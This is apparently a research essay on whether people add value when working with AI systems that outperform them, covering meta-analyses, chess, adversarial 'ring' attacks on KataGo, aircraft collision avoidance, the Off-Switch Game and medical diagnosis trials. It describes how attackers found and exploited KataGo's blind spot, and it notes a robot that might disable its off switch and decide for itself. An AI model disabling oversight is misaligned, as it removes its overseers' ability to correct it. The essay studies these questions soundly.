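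The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The comparisons that combine feedback with explanations come from only four papers, and the gain of 0.30 is compatible with no gain. None of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

In case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to defer to a better AI when they had useful information to learn from. Learning to defer can bring a pair up to the machine's level, but to do better than the machine, people must also learn which cases to decide for themselves. A better machine makes fewer errors for them to learn from. Someone who works through 30 cases with a machine that is right 99% of the time has a 74% chance of never seeing it make a mistake.

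### Newer models

The losses in the 2024 meta-analysis came from the earlier experiments. The pair trailed its better member by 0.56 in studies from 2020 and 0.47 in 2021, but roughly matched it in 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can oversee advanced AI, also points out this change.

Pairs of people and AI did slightly worse than the AI alone in 2020 and beat it by a wide margin in 2022. This may not mean that people had become better at working with AI, because their gain over working alone was about the same in both years. The same pattern would appear if later researchers happened to choose tasks on which the AI was weaker.

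Studies of generative AI have found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find new experiments, read them and update the meta-analysis. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with generative AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of 0.35, or 0.20 with outliers removed. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend not to cover the newest models.

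Pairs did better in experiments where the human and the AI handled different parts of the work, though the 2024 collection had only three of these. This is only a correlation, but it fits the argument that people and machines need rules for coordination as well as for catching errors. In one of the three, Hemmer and colleagues trained an AI to hand over the images it estimated a person would classify better. The AI alone scored 75%, people alone 67%, and the two together 84%. Dividing the work does not always help. In another of the three, people who edited AI-written summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own.

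### Errors that average accuracy does not measure

All 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings, and most measured performance with a single score such as accuracy. A referee of an early version objected to this, arguing in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes work because they worry about rare failures, which an average does not capture. The editors asked the authors to address the point, and the authors accept in the published article that it may be worth including people who lower average accuracy if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

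The person who lowers the machine's accuracy from 99% to 94.55% spoils 495 right answers for every 50 errors they correct. Keeping that person is still worthwhile if the errors they correct are, on average, more than about ten times as harmful as the ones they introduce. With the 95% accurate machine, the errors they correct need to be only more than about twice as harmful.

A ratio of ten is easy to imagine in medicine or aviation, but it applies to the errors people actually catch, and they may be no better at catching disastrous errors than trivial ones. Experiments of this size can hardly test this. In the hotel-review study, 25 people judged 30 items each, making 750 decisions in total. If a grave failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, a study of that size would probably include one or none.

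## Chess and Go programs stronger than human players

Chess players have had almost thirty years to learn to work with computers, unlike the volunteers in most laboratory experiments. In that time the programs went from playing about as well as the best humans to playing far better. Garry Kasparov beat 32 chess computers at once in 1985, which surprised few people, and lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) wrote that a $50 program for a home computer would by then crush most grandmasters.

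### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

After the defeat, Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners, in a form of the game he called Advanced Chess. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a computer running a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and proposes moves. In Advanced Chess, a player usually forms a plan, enters the moves he is considering, and checks the engine's analysis for blunders before he chooses. The six-game match ended 3–3. Both players had the same help, so the match could not show whether a person with an engine was stronger than an engine alone.

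Freestyle tournaments came closer to a test because they admitted any mixture of people and machines. The most famous took place online in 2005. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that the two entries using Hydra, a chess supercomputer with specially built hardware, were both eliminated before the quarter-finals. One engine playing without human help reached that stage. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reported that a grandmaster working with a lesser machine then completely outclassed it.

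Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the freestyle tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, roughly a thousand points below a grandmaster's. They used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

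The formula rests largely on one knockout tournament, and an entry running Hydra won the next one in the series. "Weak human" is also a little misleading. Stephen and Cramton were weak at chess, but Stephen had a master's degree in statistics and worked with databases, according to their *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. Kasparov credited them with skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions. If he was right, they used directability mainly to steer the engines' effort. They needed to know where more analysis would help, but did not need to judge moves better than an engine could. Engine designers could also work on choosing where to analyze further.

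### When the human contribution faded

By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage in adding a human to an engine. In 2017, the engine Zor won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best team of human and machine came third. Some people still repeated the older claim that a human with a machine could outperform the top supercomputers. Kasparov said this of a suitable operator in 2017, and the writer James Bridle said it of an average player with an average computer in 2018.

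One tournament in 2017 is no better evidence than one in 2005. Correspondence chess offers a longer record. Its players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the federation's 32nd world championship, described how the game changed in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023).

Until about 2017, Edwards could still win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game he reached a position from a published opening book. The book recommended castling, and engines of the time also rated it highly because it led to an extra pawn. But the defender could then blockade the board and hold a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to find. He described another discovery, from 2017, as "human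 inspired and computer confirmed", which is close to what Woods had hoped for from a joint system.

Then neural-network engines arrived. In the 32nd world final, Edwards tried to outmanoeuvre one opponent with a four-step plan in a blocked position. He thinks such plans are the main hope left for humans. He needed 37 moves to provoke a single pawn advance. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for a draw under the rules, so he tried something else and drew. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

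In the next final, Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws in 136 games. The other ten games counted as wins only because one player, a former world champion, died during the event. The ten opponents who gained those points shared the title. In August 2026, Tani's report for the following year noted that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them draws.

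Draw rates also rose in other tournaments. In a 2015 open letter titled *Correspondence Chess*, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel complained that 80–90% of games were drawn. Ten years later, in *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) put the draw rate at around 98% in many events. At that rate, one or two of the 78 games in a tournament he was organising would end in a win. He was using the tournament to test a scoring system for draws, in which a player with more material left gets three points and the opponent gets one, while players with equal material get two each.

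Draws are only indirect evidence of how much humans add, because both sides have a human and an engine. Chess may also be a draw with best play, in which case a person who sees something the engine misses may still be unable to win. A cleaner test would match today's players and their engines against the same engines alone. Still, the records are fairly consistent. Human help made a visible difference in 2005, observers doubted that it did by 2013, careful preparation still won the occasional slow game in 2017, and by the early 2020s there was hardly any sign of human help in top results.

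People still play because they enjoy the game. Entries for the preliminary rounds of the world championship rose by 23% in 2026, although Tani had been unable to find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final. An airline or a hospital would need a different reason to keep people in the loop.

### Strong engines with weak partners

Sometimes the weaker partner stays involved whether or not this improves the result. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) had strong and weak chess programs play on the same side to study how a much stronger machine should behave towards such a partner.

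Their strong program was Leela, an open-source engine whose rating they estimated at about 3050, higher than any human's. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human players at a chosen level. They mostly used a version trained on games by people at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In the "tag team" game, a coin toss before each move decided which partner played it, and the two could not consult. In "hand and brain", a variant that grandmasters also play for fun, the strong partner named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chose a move for a piece of that type.

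The researchers built three strong partners that took the weak one into account. The first, Tree, searched ahead assuming that everyone would play like Maia. The second, Expector, went through the possible results of the next two coin tosses and picked the move with the best average chance of winning. The third, Attuned, was Leela trained further on 10,000 games between mixed teams.

An invented example shows why Expector might choose a different move from Leela. One move gives the team a 70% chance of winning if the strong partner plays next, but 40% if the weak one does. A second move gives 62% and 58%. An engine that expects to play every move itself, like Leela, prefers the first. If a coin toss decides who plays next, the first move gives a 55% chance of winning and the second gives 60%, so Expector could prefer the second.

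Each of the three then joined a Maia partner against a team of Leela and another Maia. The table gives their share of the points, counting a draw as half, so 50% means the teams were equal. The paper gives slightly different figures in different places for two of the hand-and-brain results.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
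| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55–56% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The most striking case is Tree, which hardly ever took a point from Leela one-on-one but whose team beat Leela's in both games. Being weaker was not an advantage in itself, since a team of two Maias lost badly.

Hamade and colleagues also used Leela's evaluations to measure how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, Expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move and Leela lost 1.16. But Expector's partner lost an average of 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Compared with Leela, Expector gave up 0.21 points on its own moves and gained 0.84 on its partner's, so the loss of efficiency that Bainbridge had warned about was small here. Alice makes the same kind of sacrifice in the convoy example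 when she skips the shortcut.

Some of the advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A version of Expector that considered only traps scored 62.5%, and one that considered only its partner's next move scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, Tree's choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than Maia's unaided choices would have been, but its team won because the opponents made bigger mistakes after its moves. A doctor and a diagnostic program have no opponent to trap, so 57.0% is the better guide to how much accommodating a weaker partner might help elsewhere.

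The results also depended heavily on whether the strong partner had the right model of the weak one. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish, an engine of about the same strength but a very different style, Expector's share fell to 44%. With a stronger version of Maia, the Tree built for the weak version fell to 41.5%. Both did worse than Leela, which was not adapted to any partner. The opposite mismatch did less harm. Partners designed for the stronger Maia still scored between 51% and 57% with the weaker one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that partners designed for the weaker Maia took risks to exploit its errors, and that these risks backfired when a better player avoided those errors.

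A rough model of the partner can still be enough. The researchers paired 23 programs, each imitating one human player, with an Expector that had only a model of a generic player of similar rating. Its median share was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23 partners.

The team-player principles call for partners who can predict each other. In these games, only the strong partner predicted the other's moves. Maia had no model of its partner and received no explanations, yet it played better because the strong partner left it positions it could handle. Hamade and colleagues propose measuring whether a machine's actions are interpretable by whether a weaker partner can find an effective way to continue from them. This measure is demanding, but it is useful for any machine that may have to hand over control suddenly, because a machine could pass every test of explanation and still hand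 over a situation that only it could manage.

No people took part in these experiments. Maia copies human moves, but it does not learn about its partner or lose confidence in it. The coin toss gave the weak partner half the moves on average, and any of these teams would almost certainly have done better if the strong partner had played every move. The study is therefore good evidence that predictability and common ground help partners coordinate when the weaker partner has to take part.

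### A simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

The correspondence results suggest that a person can add almost nothing to a strong enough engine. The standard reply from researchers in the team-player tradition is that every machine has limits and will sooner or later meet a situation it can't handle. Go is a good test of this claim because its best programs are far stronger than any human, yet turned out to have a serious flaw.

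Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but not the network's internal workings. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

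Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting already much stronger than the best human players. More calculation helped KataGo only a little. When it examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

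The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned the trick. Playing without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time, and won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

In these games, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. It would not have given the warning that the Basic Compact calls for, and weighing KataGo's confidence against a person's would not have helped either.

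Researchers are still partly guessing at why such a strong program misjudges a ring. KataGo's developer suggested that its type of neural network, which builds up a picture of the board from small patches, had learned a local method for judging whether stones were safe that failed on large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a strong program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. It lost to a ring attack too, in 78% of games. They now suspect the cause is the training method, in which programs learn by playing against themselves. This training gives an opponent with the same blind spot no incentive to build a ring and attack it.

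### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again. Tseng and colleagues later tested attackers against newer versions of KataGo and against defences of their own. In the table, "search" means the number of positions the defending program examined before each move.

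| Defending program | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, against a new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on the newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
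| The same, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates come from different attackers at different settings, so they do not form a trend. The gift attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and did not use a ring. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing slightly in its size or the stones inside it. Humans find all the variations about equally easy to handle. The programs apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general.

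A program could learn to resist any one attack with little computing, and attackers often struggled when the defender searched more deeply. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move, but only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The attacker that won 81% against the nine-round defence won 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence did.

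### Do all machines stay brittle?

Woods makes the general argument in *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018). It assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops, as Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) sets out. Finite resources limit the range of situations a system can cope with, and because the world keeps changing, some situations will fall outside that range. Graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, is the ability to stretch when such a surprise arrives. Today that ability often comes from people who improvise, such as operators who change a failing system on the fly (Surfing Complexity, *dealing with new kinds of trouble*, 2021). Woods (2019) adds that responding to surprise takes investment beforehand. On this view, an organisation that removes its people because the machine does better on ordinary days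 gives up its ability to handle surprises.

Go gives surprisingly strong support to the first half of this argument. KataGo failed in a game with fixed rules and a small board, without any change in its environment. Neither its record against strong players nor its own estimates revealed the flaw. Developers who knew about the flaw still had not removed it a year and a half later. Anyone who argues that a machine is safe to leave unsupervised because it outperforms every human has to explain why the same reasoning would not have applied to KataGo.

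The second half, that a human partner provides the missing capacity, has much less support, because even years of expert use proved a poor way to discover where a stronger machine fails. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed their games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had ever exploited the flaw. A second program found it after training with about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training had used.

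Once the flaw was known, even a weak player could help KataGo, because a novice can learn to recognise and defend a threatened ring, a skill KataGo lacks. The player would need to step in only when a ring appeared, and so would avoid most of the wrong overrides that make a weaker partner harmful. Neither group of researchers tested such a pair, but the birdwatchers in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment benefited from a similar warning about where their AI was weak.

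This changes the role of an engaged human. Discovering the machine's blind spots during ordinary work takes an expert's judgement and a great deal of luck, but someone with a list of known blind spots needs only to recognise them. An organisation can draw up that list by paying for deliberate attacks on the machine. It could also program the list into the machine, as Wang and colleagues did with the rule against early passing. That works for a flaw that fits a simple rule, but the ring had too many variations for the training KataGo received.

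Woods's argument also applies to human operators, since their resources are finite too and he says in his slides that no role is exempt from the rules. The two assumptions do not require the extra capacity to come from a person. It might come from a second machine, provided that its weaknesses really are different from those of the first. That can be hard to arrange, as the ring attack showed by beating several programs from different makers.

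Go also doesn't test the assumption about change. KataGo failed because an opponent searched for a weakness. In flight planning, the difficult case arose from the weather, and the planner's poor route was visible on a map that pilots knew how to read. People may be better at noticing problems like this, when conditions have changed from those the machine was built for and they have other ways to see the change. Go players have no such separate source of information, because they and the program have only the same board to go on.

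## Aircraft collision avoidance: when the machine has the final say

Airline pilots must follow instructions from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. TCAS is a last defence against mid-air collisions, and it usually issues its instructions about half a minute before the two aircraft would meet. Unlike Go players, who see the same board as their programs, pilots in those last seconds often have worse information than TCAS and no time to check its instructions.

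### How TCAS works

Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies to signals with data such as the aircraft's altitude. TCAS sends signals to nearby transponders, tracks how far away each aircraft is, and divides that distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. For example, two airliners seven nautical miles apart and closing at 700 knots would be closest in 36 seconds. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from Europe's air traffic management organisation, traces this idea to a 1956 paper by John Morrel. An alert based on time gives a crew the same amount of warning whether the other aircraft is a slow propeller plane or a fast jet.

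TCAS first alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point. If the danger persists, it issues an order about vertical speed, such as "climb" or "descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. The pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds of the order. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange data so that their orders are in opposite directions.

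### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying over southern Germany at the same altitude and at right angles to each other. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, as well as a delayed Airbus, from two workstations. His colleague was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his screens without his knowledge, and had also cut the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own warning about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

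| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both aircraft start down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb order; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
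| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. The Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent twice, but nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS took priority. Their flight manual gave them little reason to, because it described looking outside and following the controller's instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. International rules at the time also left captains free to use their "best judgement and full authority".

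Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. But the BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The accident is therefore poor evidence that TCAS's instructions were better than the controller's. It shows much more clearly what can happen when a controller and an automated system each give orders without information about the other's.

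Aviation had to decide whether crews should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflict, and there were good reasons to choose TCAS. It coordinates both aircraft and updates its data every second, while the Zurich radar image refreshed every 12 seconds. A rule that put the controller first might not have prevented this collision. The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so its crew would presumably still have descended.

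TCAS also had a weakness. It could reverse its orders if a crew went the wrong way, but only after the aircraft had separated by more than 100 feet in the new direction. Because both aircraft were descending together, that condition was never met. Engineers had already developed a change that would have reversed the orders in time, provided the Boeing's crew then complied. Europe made a version with better reversal logic mandatory in December 2015. Like the chess engines that had the wrong model of a weaker partner, TCAS performed poorly when a crew did not behave as its designers had assumed.

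### How the rules changed

Two months after the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, wrote to governments. Its letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), asked them to stress in their manuals that pilots must follow TCAS orders and never manoeuvre against them, even if a controller gives conflicting instructions. In October 2002, the BFU recommended writing that duty into the international rules. Both the international procedures and European law now contain it. The European rule, reproduced in *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, prohibits any response in the opposite direction to the order.

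Pilots may still refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft. A stall warning, for example, takes precedence. But they may not refuse just because they think they can see the other aircraft and expect to miss it. According to EUROCONTROL, pilots have little chance of telling in the moment whether the aircraft they see is the one that triggered the order, and the other aircraft may be about to change course in response to its own order.

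The rules move responsibility with authority. Once a pilot leaves the assigned altitude to follow TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft involved apart. Once the pilot reports the TCAS order, the controller must not try to change their paths. According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that ignores an order effectively takes on responsibility for that separation. The rules avoid the double bind that Woods described, because the controller does not have to answer for a manoeuvre he cannot overrule.

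In a recent modelling study, the logic of the current TCAS version cut the risk of a mid-air collision about twentyfold, not counting other sources of failure such as faulty tracking. EUROCONTROL calls the pilot's response the most important single factor in how well the system works, and acknowledges that pilots do not always follow the system's orders. Some Airbus aircraft now let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre instead, while the crew monitor it. By September 2021, about a third of A330s and of the A320 family had this function enabled.

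### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in fighter aircraft goes further than TCAS by taking the controls. It is for pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, perhaps because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16.

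The system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control only when further delay would leave too little room to recover. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and gives control back to the pilot.

The system's designers required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly fast and close to the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up early would spoil their missions and might put them in danger, and they would have good reason to switch it off. The system therefore waits until the last moment, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is about to pull up anyway.

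Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, as Defence Blog notes, so a conscious pilot keeps some authority. Auto GCAS acts unless the pilot prevents it, whereas TCAS on most airliners depends on the pilot to act. This difference matters most when the pilot cannot act. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes one such rescue, the fourth confirmed save of an aircraft.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 and says it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into the ground. The count of saves does not show how often the system intervened needlessly, but each save is fairly convincing because the system acts when the aircraft has almost no time left to avoid the ground.

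Garmin's automatic landing system for small civil aircraft leaves more of the choice to the crew. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency. The system engaged by itself after a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure near Denver. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they chose to let it land the aircraft given the ice, cloud and mountains around them.

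### What pilots gave up and what they kept

Aviation gave up directability in the last seconds before a possible collision. Pilots must follow a TCAS order rather than decide whether it is needed. They sometimes consider an order unnecessary, most often when two aircraft are levelling off at neighbouring altitudes, and many such orders are unnecessary. But EUROCONTROL says that nobody can reliably tell which ones until investigators have analysed the recorded data. This is an extreme form of Woods's filtering problem, so letting pilots choose would probably do more harm than good.

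Predictability matters more when the machine has the final say, because each crew's safety depends on the other crew following its machine's orders. EUROCONTROL warns that a wrong response can create more risk than having no system. Pilots and controllers maintain common ground with fixed phrases. If a controller's instruction conflicts with the machine's order, the pilot replies "unable, TCAS RA", where RA stands for resolution advisory, the formal name for such an order. When the danger has passed, the pilot reports "clear of conflict" and the controller takes over again. This exchange is a small Basic Compact, since everyone learns from it when responsibility changes hands.

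False alarms also matter more when people have to obey. Prototypes from around 1970 worked in staged tests, but airlines could not have used them in busy airspace, where constant false alarms would have destroyed crews' trust. Engineers are still reducing the number of false alarms. ACAS Xa, a successor that Europe approved in March 2025, issued about 60% fewer orders than TCAS in a European validation study, and its logic was safer overall. The safety gain was about 47% when one of the two pilots did not follow the order.

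### When a machine should obey

The argument for obeying TCAS depends on the machine having the right goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when a machine's goal might be wrong. It models a robot that is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

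If the person always judges correctly, the robot never loses by asking. She lets good actions go ahead and stops bad ones, so her decision gives the robot useful information. If she makes mistakes, asking can lead to a worse outcome. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

For a robot whose belief about the value of an action follows a normal distribution, they derived the expected gain from asking, compared with the best the robot could do without asking:

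Gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

μ is the value the robot expects the action to have, and σ² is the variance of its belief, which measures its uncertainty. S measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its true value rises, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is worth more when the robot is less certain and the person's decisions reflect what is good for her. It is worth less when she often overrules a robot that is confident its action matters a lot.

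To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose an action is worth 10 points if the robot has understood its owner correctly and −40 if it has not, while being switched off is worth 0. The owner allows 80% of good actions and stops 80% of bad ones.

| Chance that the action is bad | Average result if the robot acts | Average result if it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 7.84 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.4 |
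| 30% | −5.0 | 3.2 |

Asking is better when more than about 6% of such actions are bad. If the true figure is 1%, asking loses the owner 1.66 points per action compared with acting, because she stops many actions that would have helped her. But the robot has to use its own estimate. If it estimates 1% when the true figure is 30%, it will act without asking and lose 8.2 points compared with asking. If these are the only two possibilities, it should ask when there is more than about a 17% chance that it has misjudged her goals this badly.

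In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders. If people sometimes give orders that do not serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that follows every order. But its performance suffers if its model of those preferences leaves out something the person cares about. They suggest robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

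Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot very unsure of itself leads it to ask more but accomplish less, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their model has only one decision and one source of information about what the person wants. A robot that could learn the person's preferences in some other way might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

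### Machines with broader tasks

In this model's terms, TCAS is an unusually easy case. Almost everyone on board an airliner wants to avoid a collision, so there is little doubt about the goal, and a pilot with a few seconds to judge adds little information. The machine's power is also limited, because its orders concern only vertical speed, usually move the aircraft at most a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude, and end when the danger has passed.

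Even here the goal has exceptions. Air forces sometimes send fighters to fly close to an airliner that has stopped answering its radio. TCAS could treat the fighter as a threat and order the airliner to dodge, which the fighter's pilot might take as a hostile move. EUROCONTROL's solution is for the fighter's pilot to switch off its altitude reports, or its civil transponder altogether, so that TCAS gives no such order. Withholding information from the machine in this way is practical only because such exceptions are few and everyone knows about them in advance.

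A program that ran an airline's entire schedule would have to choose between people's interests far more often than a collision avoidance system does. During a storm it might have to either strand 200 holidaymakers overnight or make 30 people miss a connection to a funeral. It could predict every delay better than the staff and still rank the delays wrongly by importance. The staff would usually have minutes or hours to object, and a veto would not cause a collision. Better predictions alone would therefore not justify giving the program the final say.

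Such a program might also learn to predict what passengers and managers want better than the staff could. That would be an argument for giving it more authority, because its actions would be less likely to be bad. But the evidence couldn't be the program's own confidence, since KataGo was confident until just before it lost. For collision avoidance, evidence comes from simulations, flight recorders and years of monitoring, and there is a fairly clear definition of failure. People who disagree about how to treat stranded passengers may not agree on which of the program's past decisions were mistakes.

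The aviation result extends more easily to narrow safeguards than to general-purpose machines. Neither TCAS nor Auto GCAS plans the flight or chooses the mission. Both work like the policies that Klein and colleagues described, which set limits on an agent from outside. Similarly, a company could have a simple program block any payment over a set limit, even if both an employee and a more capable AI system want to approve it. The program would not need to be able to decide what the company should buy.

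These safeguards can still fail, particularly when they interact. On airliners, a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground overrides TCAS. EUROCONTROL reports that jamming or faking satellite navigation signals can set off this warning at cruising altitude. During the false warning and for ten seconds after it, TCAS does not issue the instructions that the crew are supposed to obey.

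## Medical diagnosis with models that outscore doctors

A pilot has about half a minute to respond to a collision warning, but a doctor can usually take time to question a machine's advice by looking up a disease, ordering another test or asking a colleague. Medicine is therefore a good place to find out whether time and better communication let people improve on a machine that outscores them.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that started much of the current argument. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Half could use ChatGPT (running GPT-4) along with their usual reference sources. The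 doctors with ChatGPT had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The score covers more than whether the diagnosis was right. Each case was worth 19 points: 12 for the evidence for and against each diagnosis, three for naming plausible diagnoses, and four for the final diagnosis and next steps. A program that writes thorough lists without getting tired has an advantage on the 12 evidence points, so the gap between 92% and 74% does not mean GPT-4 found the right disease that much more often.

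Doctors who could use a program that scored much higher than they did gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of how the prompts were worded. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the doctors had no training in writing one.

### A workflow built for collaboration

Many of the same researchers then tried to build a better partner from the same model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions but no extra training. The program analysed the case separately from the doctor, then produced a table of all the diagnoses either had proposed, showing who had suggested each one and a short critique of it. The doctor could discuss any of it with the program before submitting final answers.

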